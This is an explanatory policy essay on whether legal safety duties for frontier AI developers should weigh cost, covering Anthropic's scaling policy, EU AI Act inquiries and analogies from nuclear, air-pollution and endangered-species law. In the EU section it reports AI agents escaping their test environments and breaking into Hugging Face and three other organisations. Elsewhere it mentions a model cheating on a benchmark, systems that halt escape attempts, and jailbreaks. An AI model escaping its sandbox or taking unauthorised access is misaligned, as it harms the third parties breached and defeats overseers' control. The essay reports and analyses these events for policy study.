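Much of the American delay, however, came from having to write a separate rule, with its own evidence, for each substance. A general duty on developers does not need that step. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, the European Commission does not have to prove that each new hazard is dangerous before the obligation applies. The Commission could still be reluctant to bring cases, but it is too early to tell because its power to impose fines is only a few months old.

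## How AI developers and regulators have treated demanding duties

No frontier developer has yet worked under a law that clearly disregards cost, but Anthropic's public promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind came close to one. The promise stood for more than two years, until Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. The employee who led the change has described the promise's effects inside the company. The European Commission has begun to use its powers over frontier developers.

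### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, count eleven companies that have followed. Anthropic paired levels of model capability with sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. It had to delay development if a model was about to reach a new level and the safeguards were not ready. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when scaling gets ahead of safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels".

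This was closer to HSE's tolerability limit than to a duty to reduce risk as far as possible, because Anthropic had no duty to reduce a risk further once it was acceptable. Above the limit, however, Anthropic could not use expense to justify continuing.

Williams and Freund trace how successive versions of Anthropic's policy widened an exception for careless rivals. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if even one other developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but it would then have to press the American government to act.

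Anthropic could also change what the promise required. In May 2025 it activated its third level of protections, which guard mainly against people with basic scientific training using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the matching security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said attackers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards with a jailbreak (a trick that makes a model answer forbidden requests) than to steal the model. That may well be right, but a company that writes its own strict rule can usually find a good reason to relax it.

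On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached the next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include the threshold.

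### A published judgement instead of a pause

Anthropic has revised the new policy several times, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. This version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For example, it recommends that before using AI that can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

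Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision.

This test is cost-balanced but looser than ALARP. Anthropic does not have to give safety extra weight, and it can count benefits to the whole world, which HSE's draft checklist left out. It also judges a model as a whole instead of taking safeguards one at a time. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $1 trillion and carries a risk valued at $100 billion. The model passes because its benefits justify the risk. ALARP would still require a $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk, because the safeguard would remove $50 billion of risk. A developer applying only Anthropic's test could leave it out.

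Anthropic would still delay its work if it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would hold back until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. It would also contain the risk if all its rivals had done so.

Williams and Freund point out that these clauses reverse Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because it then keeps the weaker safeguards instead of the strong ones the old policy required. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

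### What the strict rule did inside the company

Holden Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own. Speaking for himself and not the company, he argues that a safety policy should seek the most risk reduction per unit of cost to the business. His concern is safety work rather than profits. Very expensive demands that bring little safety take time from the employees who care most about risk, who do much of the compliance work. Such demands also encourage colleagues to comply with the wording of a rule but not its purpose, and turn people against safety work in general.

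In the earlier notation, this means ranking each safeguard by *qᵢ* / *Cᵢ*, the risk it removes divided by its cost. A $10 million safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10 million would rank above the $1 billion safeguard that lowers it by one in a million, because it removes ten times as much risk per dollar. The ranking sets the order in which to adopt safeguards but not how many to adopt. With a disproportion factor of 10 and lives valued at $10 million, ALARP would require both. A company that followed only the ranking could adopt the cheaper one and decide that the other was too painful.

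Karnofsky's account also supports the fear that severe consequences distort testing. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, its policy would have called for a pause or slowdown, which could have badly damaged the company without much visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the threshold or that safeguards were on track, but did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. This is one person's testimony, and he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. But this pressure is awkward for an employee to admit, and his account fits Anthropic's own remarks about Claude Opus 4.6.

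Some targets were also out of reach. The next set of safeguards would have had to protect models from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far off.

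This problem comes more from setting a fixed limit that nobody can meet than from ignoring cost. A British duty to do what is "practicable" also applies regardless of cost, but Anthropic would not have breached it by failing to do something impossible.

The strict rule produced results where the target was achievable. Anthropic's researchers prioritized filters that resist jailbreaks largely because the policy required them. Making the filters work took help from engineers, customer support staff and the companies that sell Claude on other platforms, many of whom had different priorities. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without a very similar policy. FAR.AI later failed to find a reliable way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which is consistent with his view. But it also failed to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so other developers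 can evidently achieve similar protection.

The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes stealing a large model slower. Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. Even the work on jailbreaks may not have been worth all the effort.

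Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from having a public goal that the leadership supported, and much less from the threat of a pause. The new policy therefore relies on a roadmap of ambitious but non-binding goals. One was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this in October, almost three months early. That is an encouraging start, although Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident from the outset that it could meet it, and judged the result itself. A goal that required Anthropic to give up a profitable release would be a better test.

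### The critics, and a delay that no rule required

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. It would cause much less alarm if Anthropic judged the danger unacceptably high in a risk report and defended the release anyway. Other companies might also copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact.

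They also suggest promises Anthropic could have made without waiting for rivals, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing its most capable models. These would have cost it far less than a pause.

Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by arguing that Anthropic's other options were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed a pause would leave it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless rivals, but that would have rewarded it for arguing that its own added risk was small. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise openly was better, partly because they had already thought a real pause unlikely.

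Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nevertheless delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the main aims were better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company might extend the delay in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

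Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. The delay does not refute that, because Amodei presented it as a voluntary decision and six weeks is very short compared with the years stronger security might take. But it makes unilateral restraint look less ruinous than it seemed in February. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the eventual cost.

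Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader replying to StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. If so, it would have given up very little by delaying. Anthropic has begun to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and they may be able to find out.

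Developers accept strict rules more readily when they lose little by stopping. Fortune (2026) describes a new OpenAI monitoring system that automatically pauses a model if staff cannot resolve an alert about its behaviour within 30 minutes. Anthropic has a system that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment. As Fortune describes them, neither system makes an exception for tasks considered too valuable to interrupt. Interrupting a task may waste a few minutes of computing time, whereas stopping a whole training programme could make a company lose its place in the industry.

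### Whether falling behind is a cost or a risk

Anthropic justified its rewrite by arguing that if it alone stopped, careless rivals would determine the pace of development. That argument combines lost sales, lost usefulness and added risk, but a cost-blind duty does not treat all three the same way.

If every rival were as careful as Anthropic, falling behind would lose Anthropic just as many customers but make nobody less safe. The risk argument for keeping up is therefore separate from the commercial one, and it is only as strong as the difference in care between the developers. On Gray Swan's measure of cheating, for example, Anthropic could not claim that losing ground to OpenAI would make the world more dangerous, but it could claim this about xAI, whose model cheated far more often.

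A simple model shows what else the argument needs. Suppose the outcome depends on which developer first builds a superintelligence. Let *p* be the chance that the careful developer gets there first if it keeps racing, and let Δ be how much lower the chance of catastrophe would be in its hands than in a rival's. Let *a* be the extra risk that comes from its presence making everyone hurry. Racing lowers the total risk only if

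*p* × Δ > *a*.

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic using illustrative figures. The reader supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds the technology quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does, and concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet. These figures make Δ 20 percentage points. But if Anthropic is one of four equally placed contenders, *p* is one-quarter and *p* × Δ is 5 points. Anthropic would then do better to stop if its presence in the race raises everyone's risk by more than 5 points.

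Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that *a* is greater than zero, since "being ahead also accelerates the field". But Amodei argues that a leading company can also raise its rivals' standards, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies take more interest in that practice. The formula leaves out this effect, which would lower the risk even when a rival wins.

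Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so copying them would not justify the race. Amodei also concedes that a company can influence others without being in the lead, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore perhaps fall back a little, keep much of its influence and speed up the field less. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and stories about recruitment are not enough to determine how large *a* is.

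The model is also too kind to racing where several systems could each escape control, because their risks then add up, whoever finishes first.

A cost-blind duty that covers only the developer's own model rules out this whole argument, so a developer that could not make its model safe enough would have to hold it back. Under a cost-blind duty to reduce total risk, the developer could argue that stopping would increase that risk, but could not cite its lost revenue. Under ALARP, by contrast, the lost customers might count, but the danger from a rival's model normally would not.

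A duty to reduce total risk would be very hard to enforce against a developer that wanted to continue, even though it sounds the most sensible. To argue that continuing reduces total risk, the developer would have to estimate how careless its competitors are, with even less information than it has about itself and the same financial interest in the answer. If the law put the burden of proof on the developer, as *Edwards* does, this argument would usually fail for lack of evidence. A regulator with access to several companies could judge it much better.

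### When the rule binds everyone

If a law makes every developer stop at the same point, a careful developer no longer falls behind a careless one. The remaining drawbacks of stopping are mostly lost money, time and usefulness. The best reason for excusing a developer from a strict duty is that it would fall behind careless competitors, and this reason therefore applies to promises made alone and much less to legislation.

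Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers to agree. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also wanted these developers to come from several countries and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

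In November, Amodei proposed American legislation that revives much of the old promise for the whole industry. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a call for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, but is prepared to accept one four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too.

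Karnofsky doubts that one company's restraint would persuade the others to follow, because some close competitors would see it as an opportunity. That is a reason against a unilateral promise, but also a good reason for a law, which does not depend on rivals' goodwill.

American legislation would still not cover developers in other countries. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stops alone could lose its lead within a few months. If all the American companies stopped together with a lead near the top of that range, they might have half a year or more before a Chinese developer caught up. After that, the trade-off between one developer's risk and another's would return, now between American and Chinese developers.

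Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve this problem, it should campaign harder for such regulation. The company's record in 2026 is uneven. A draft bill leaked from the company in October, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

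### The European Commission's first inquiries

An EU law already covers every company that offers a qualifying model on the EU market. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, and its first inquiries concern AI agents that escaped their tests. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that during security evaluations in July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations over the summer.

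Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays reporting by Euronews that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the companies' models, sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed this at a summit in Dublin in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

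Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December, though it may not decide until January. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were still studying the companies' answers.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about its scope, and that some argue a research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, a developer could owe no duty under the Act for what a model does during research before release. That would leave a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because Anthropic itself expects the near-term danger of sabotage by misaligned models to arise mainly inside AI companies, where the models could influence how their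 successors are trained. The Commission could reply that once an agent has broken into someone else's computers, the activity is no longer confined to research.

The Commission might win these cases without deciding whether cost is an excuse. Since the incidents, Anthropic has blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. If such an ordinary measure would have prevented the break-ins, omitting it would be hard to defend under either duty. Cost would matter only if the Commission insisted on a very expensive safeguard.

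Even then, the cap on fines would give developers a reason to weigh cost in practice. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion would risk at most $600 million, which is less than the $1 billion safeguard. The largest fine would exceed the price of the safeguard only if turnover were above about $33 billion, and a company would also consider its chance of not being caught. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the provider much more, but officials may hesitate to use such a drastic power.

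The AI Office sent its requests within about ten weeks of gaining its powers, which is some evidence against the fear that demanding duties go unenforced. However, it was responding to break-ins that had already publicly embarrassed both companies. A developer that quietly decided against an expensive safeguard would leave officials with much less evidence. If companies that disclose their failures are the first to face fines, others may report less, under the same kind of pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, but the developer is usually the first to know that one has happened.

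## Duties that combine a fixed limit with balancing

A legislature can treat cost differently for different safeguards. In a hybrid duty, one part applies regardless of cost and the other allows cost to be weighed against safety. Britain already does this with its three bands of risk. American laws on nuclear power, air pollution and wildlife draw the line between the two parts in different places. A legislature could also use balancing throughout but give safety more weight as the possible disaster gets bigger.

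Suppose a developer is ready to release a model, but its security team wants better protection against theft first. Serving customers means copying the model's weights to many data centres, which gives thieves more chances to steal them. Thieves could strip out the stolen model's safeguards and use it to design a pathogen. The extra protection would delay the release by six months and cost the developer $3 billion in business it would never win back.

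The team estimates that the protection would lower the chance of theft over the model's life from 2% to 1%, and that one theft in a million would end in human extinction. The protection would therefore lower the chance of extinction by

(0.02 − 0.01) × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million.

At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $800 million, so the developer could release the model now under a duty that only requires balancing. These figures are invented, and a real team's estimate of how often theft leads to extinction could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

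### Adequate protection at nuclear plants

Under American law, the operator of a nuclear plant must give the public "adequate protection" whatever it costs, and the regulator may demand further improvements only if they are worth their cost. This prevents operators from using expense to excuse a basic danger and the regulator from ordering small improvements indefinitely.

The rule came out of a dispute over "backfits", the changes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) orders at plants it has already licensed. The NRC's predecessor first wrote a rule about backfits in 1970, when reactor technology was changing fast. By the end of the decade, critics were attacking it from both sides. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the 1970 rule had not made regulators systematically examine whether older plants needed improving. An NRC task force later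 complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some cases might have made plants less safe. In 1985 the NRC decided to order a backfit, in general, only if the change increased safety substantially and the increase justified the cost.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, threw out the new rule after the advocacy group sued. The court held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and must then impose it on every plant "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". The NRC may weigh costs as strictly as it likes when deciding whether to require more, because the law does not oblige it to go beyond adequate protection.

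The NRC had already accepted that cost did not excuse operators from meeting the existing standard. But it wanted to weigh costs whenever it changed the standard, and the court did not allow this. That restriction would matter a great deal for frontier AI because knowledge of what models can do changes every few months. Developers and regulators would probably argue more about whether to tighten the limit than about whether a model met last year's limit. If regulators could weigh cost when deciding whether to tighten it, the limit would gradually become a cost-balanced one.

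The NRC issued a clearer rule in 1988. The NRC says that, under this rule, economic costs do not count in "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate protection". The same court upheld the 1988 rule, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

The D.C. Circuit also relied on two older decisions that would limit the arguments an AI developer could make. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a company start building a reactor before regulators had found that it would be safe to run, but warned that the company might lose everything it had spent. Under the same rule, a developer could not justify releasing a model by pointing to the billions it had already spent on training. In 1973 the NRC's predecessor held that the need for a plant's electricity could not justify greater danger, since that need does not make the plant safer. Anthropic takes the opposite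 approach in its current policy, under which it asks whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

To weigh costs against benefits above the limit, the NRC needs a dollar value for avoided radiation, which it set in 2022 at $5,200 per person-rem. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The NRC got this figure by multiplying the value of preventing a death, about $9 million, by the chance that such a dose causes a fatal cancer, a little under 6 in 10,000. An improvement that avoided 10,000 person-rem would be worth $52 million in health benefits. Model theft has no comparable unit, because nobody knows how much harm an average stolen model does.

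Whether the developer in the example has to wait would depend on where the regulator set the limit. If adequate protection meant a chance of theft of no more than 1%, the developer would have to accept the six-month delay regardless of its $3 billion cost. If the limit were 5%, the developer would already comply, and the regulator could demand the extra protection only if it was worth $3 billion. Because it is worth only $800 million, the developer would not have to wait.

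The weak point is the word "adequate". The D.C. Circuit accepted that the word allows some risk and that its meaning is not self-evident. Officials who know that a 1% limit would cost developers billions can choose 5% without mentioning cost. A court can strike down a rule if officials openly considered cost when setting it, but it would struggle to detect that they had done so privately.

### A minimum set by the best plants

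In 1990, after EPA had made little progress with health-based limits on toxic air pollution, Congress based minimum requirements on what the best-controlled plants achieve. Whatever the cost, an existing plant must control its emissions at least as well as the average of the best 12% of plants in its industry, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant. EPA may require more, but must take cost into account when it does.

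EPA can calculate this minimum from plants' measured emissions alone, without identifying a safe dose, which it could never do for vinyl chloride. It also has less reason to fear closing an entire industry, since some plants already emit at about the required level.

Frontier AI has fewer than 30 developers, so a similar law would set the limit at the average for the best five. Suppose their chances of theft are 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 1.5%. The average is 1%, so the developer in the example, at 2%, would have to delay its release. The regulator would collect the figures and average them, but the limit would depend on the rivals' security.

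Averaging also weakens the ratchet effect. If the best developer cut its chance of theft from 0.5% to zero, the minimum would fall only from 1% to 0.9%. One company could not force an extravagant safeguard on the others, and would have less reason to fear inventing one. But a real breakthrough would also take longer to become compulsory.

The minimum is weak if the companies used to set it have poor security. If the best five developers each had a 10% chance of theft, the minimum would allow a 10% chance. Congress anticipated this problem and told EPA to review the remaining risk within eight years of setting a standard. If the most exposed person still faces an added lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, EPA must decide whether public health needs a stricter standard. A federal court confirmed in 2008 that EPA doesn't have to reduce every risk below one in a million. EPA usually treats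 a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 as acceptable, then considers cost when it decides how much extra margin of safety to require.

This order works reasonably well for carcinogens, because the minimum removes a lot of pollution quickly and regulators can leave the harder argument about health until later. Waiting eight years would make little sense for extinction risk, so an AI regulator would have to review the remaining risk before release. That review would require the estimate that the minimum was supposed to make unnecessary.

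Security is also harder to compare than emissions. Inspectors can measure emissions with an instrument in a chimney, but a developer that knows of no theft of its models may have excellent protection, may have attracted no capable thieves, or may have lost a copy without noticing.

### A factor that grows with the disaster

A law could instead keep balancing throughout but require cost to exceed benefit by a larger multiple as the possible disaster becomes bigger. British regulators already expect the disproportion factor to rise with severity, though they have no formula. One simple version would be

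*D* = 1 + log₁₀ *N*,

where *N* is the number of people the disaster would kill. The factor is 1 for a single death and rises by 1 each time the number of deaths grows tenfold. It is 5 for a disaster that kills 10,000 people and about 11 for one that kills everyone.

A rising factor is meant to correct a feature of plain balancing that many people find wrong. Under plain balancing, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people counts the same as 8,000 deaths in separate accidents. But people can mourn, investigate and rebuild after the accidents, while extinction leaves no one to do so. A rising factor gives that difference some weight without requiring anyone to put a price on it.

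The developer in the example would have to spend up to $8.8 billion (11 times $800 million), so it would have to accept the $3 billion delay. With a fixed factor of 3, the limit would be $2.4 billion, so the developer could release the model now. The developer would do the calculation first, and a regulator or court would then decide whether to believe it.

An economist might object that the formula counts deaths twice, since the value of the risk removed already includes the number of deaths. Under the formula, a developer would have to spend more than twice as much to prevent one expected death from extinction as to prevent one expected death from a disaster that kills 10,000. Supporters could answer that they intend this difference.

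More seriously, the factor sets no upper limit on risk. A developer could release an extremely dangerous model once the cost of every remaining safeguard was grossly disproportionate. A rising factor therefore needs a tolerability limit above it, like the top British band. The factor also gives limited protection against a bad estimate. If the security team thought that one theft in 10 million would end in extinction, instead of one in a million, the protection would be worth $80 million. Eleven times that is $880 million, so the developer could refuse to add the protection.

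### A rule that only a public body may set aside

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or authorise projects that would jeopardise the survival of a protected species. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* describes how the Supreme Court applied the Act in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). The authorities listed the snail darter, a small fish, as endangered in 1975, while the Tellico Dam in Tennessee was under construction. The dam was about 90% complete when an appeals court stopped most of the remaining work in January 1977. Closing its gates would have flooded the fish's only known habitat. The Court held that the gates had to stay open. It acknowledged that this would sacrifice the project's benefits and many millions of dollars of public money, but found that the Act's wording "admits of no exception".

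Later that year Congress created an exemption. A project that threatens a species must still stop unless a committee of senior officials votes to let it go ahead. The committee has six federal members and a representative of the affected state, and an exemption needs five votes. In the ordinary procedure, the committee must find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it is regionally or nationally important. The applicant must then pay for measures that reduce the harm, for as long as the project lasts.

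The exemption process is meant to avoid absurd results without letting officials quietly ignore the rule. An agency that wants to build a dam must ask other officials for an exemption. Those officials hold hearings and publish their reasons, so voters can see who decided to risk a species and why.

Agencies have seldom applied for an exemption. By 2017 the Congressional Research Service had counted six applications in more than four decades, three of which ended before a decision. The committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico in January 1979, and its chairman called the dam "ill-conceived and uneconomical". Congress then exempted the dam through a spending-bill clause that the House had accepted with little discussion. The snail darter disappeared from that stretch of river, although biologists later found small populations elsewhere.

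The committee, nicknamed the God Squad, did grant an exemption in 1979 for the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened a resting place of whooping cranes. The parties had already agreed to restrict the dam's operation and set up a $7.5 million fund for the birds' habitat. The committee granted another exemption in 1992 for timber sales in Oregon, but officials withdrew it after litigation, according to *The God Squad from Hell* by the environmental group NRDC.

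Agencies usually consult wildlife officials early and change a project enough to avoid the problem, so these low numbers do not mean that the rule stopped almost everything. The Congressional Research Service adds that applicants may not want to be seen as favoring a species' extinction, even if the species is unattractive.

In March 2026 the committee met for the first time in more than 30 years and exempted oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee took 15 minutes, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (2026), and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) records a unanimous vote. It used a different clause, under which it must grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires one. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee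 ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) confirms that this was the clause's first use.

Fisheries officials had found that, without precautions, the operations could jeopardise the Rice's whale. They estimated that 51 were left. But companies were already following the required precautions, and none had applied for an exemption. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that the Secretary accepted that operations did not face a halt but wanted to remove the threat that a court might cause one. In June a federal court dismissed a related lawsuit because the exemption had left nothing to decide. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the exemption still faced several challenges in July.

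An AI law modelled on the Act might forbid the release of a dangerous model without the stronger theft protection, unless a public committee granted an exemption. The developer in the example would have to delay by default. It could apply for an exemption, but the ordinary American procedure can take 280 days even without extensions, and the developer would finish installing the protection before the committee voted. The slow procedure would therefore discourage applications over short delays, leaving the committee with the long ones. A developer facing a three-year delay would probably apply, and would have to explain why it couldn't, for example, offer the model to a few vetted customers in the meantime.

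The events of March 2026 suggest that the main weakness is the security exemption. Under a similar clause, a defence secretary could claim that a six-month delay would let Chinese developers catch up, and the committee would have to grant the exemption. This argument would be much easier to make for frontier AI than it was for whales, because the American lead is, by Amodei's estimate, no more than 6 to 12 months. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by holding security exemptions to the same tests as other exemptions, with secret hearings where necessary. Congress could still exempt a developer directly, as it did with the dam.

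An exemption from an extinction rule is also harder to justify when humans are the species at risk. A committee can reasonably decide that a dam is worth more than one population of fish, but it is hard to imagine benefits that would justify a substantial chance of killing everyone. A committee might still reasonably excuse a developer from a long delay that would remove only a tiny part of the risk.

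### Where the AI proposals fit

Koessler and colleagues propose an arrangement close to that of American nuclear regulators, who use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate, but with a softer limit. A company or regulator first decides how much risk to accept. It then models how the harm could happen, and works out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under.

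For model theft, the calculation might look like this. Let *R* be the accepted chance of extinction, and let *h* be the chance that a theft leads to extinction. The highest acceptable chance of theft, *t*, is then

*t* = *R* / *h*.

If *R* is 1 in 100 million and *h* is 1 in a million, *t* is 1%. Once someone has done this calculation, the security team only has to show that it has kept the chance of theft below 1%, rather than estimate the chance of human extinction before every release.

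Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing *R* in advance makes it harder for a company to judge a risk acceptable just because it wants to release the model, and helps it divide its safety budget more consistently between dangers. But they would not base a decision on the limit alone while risk estimates remain so unreliable. The developer in the example could still release the model with its 2% above the limit if other evidence reassured it.

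They also leave open how far the cost of safeguards should influence the limit. They list this as one of three value judgements that whoever sets the limit must make, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how to treat uncertainty. The D.C. Circuit forbade the NRC to consider cost when making this kind of decision. A limit that already takes cost into account can still prevent a developer from arguing later that it can't afford to comply, but it protects the public less than its firm wording suggests.

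The EU's Code of Practice gives developers more freedom to set the limit but is stricter about what happens when they fail to meet it. Developers set their own risk tiers, but must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards, and say which thieves their security is meant to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. A developer should delay release, whatever the cost, if its present protection falls short of its own goal and the risk is therefore unacceptable. If the protection meets the goal, the developer can release now. The developer makes both judgements first, although the AI Office can question them.

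Anthropic's draft federal bill reverses the nuclear arrangement by bringing cost into the decision to stop a model. In June, the company had called for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Under the leaked draft, as reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

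The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

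The outcome in the example would probably depend on whether the risk counts as "imminent." Extinction easily exceeds 50 deaths, but a 2% chance of theft over several years, followed by a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, is hard to call imminent. The department would probably lose, and the developer could release the model. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, so those might still require some of the protection. But the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the limit as knowledge improved. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would at least set standards for the evaluators.

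Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the blocking power in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino compared the power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers, and said that a court should apply a meaningful standard because governments could abuse the power to halt a model. But Cimino also accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed, and that the risk thresholds, which came from California law, probably deserved another look.

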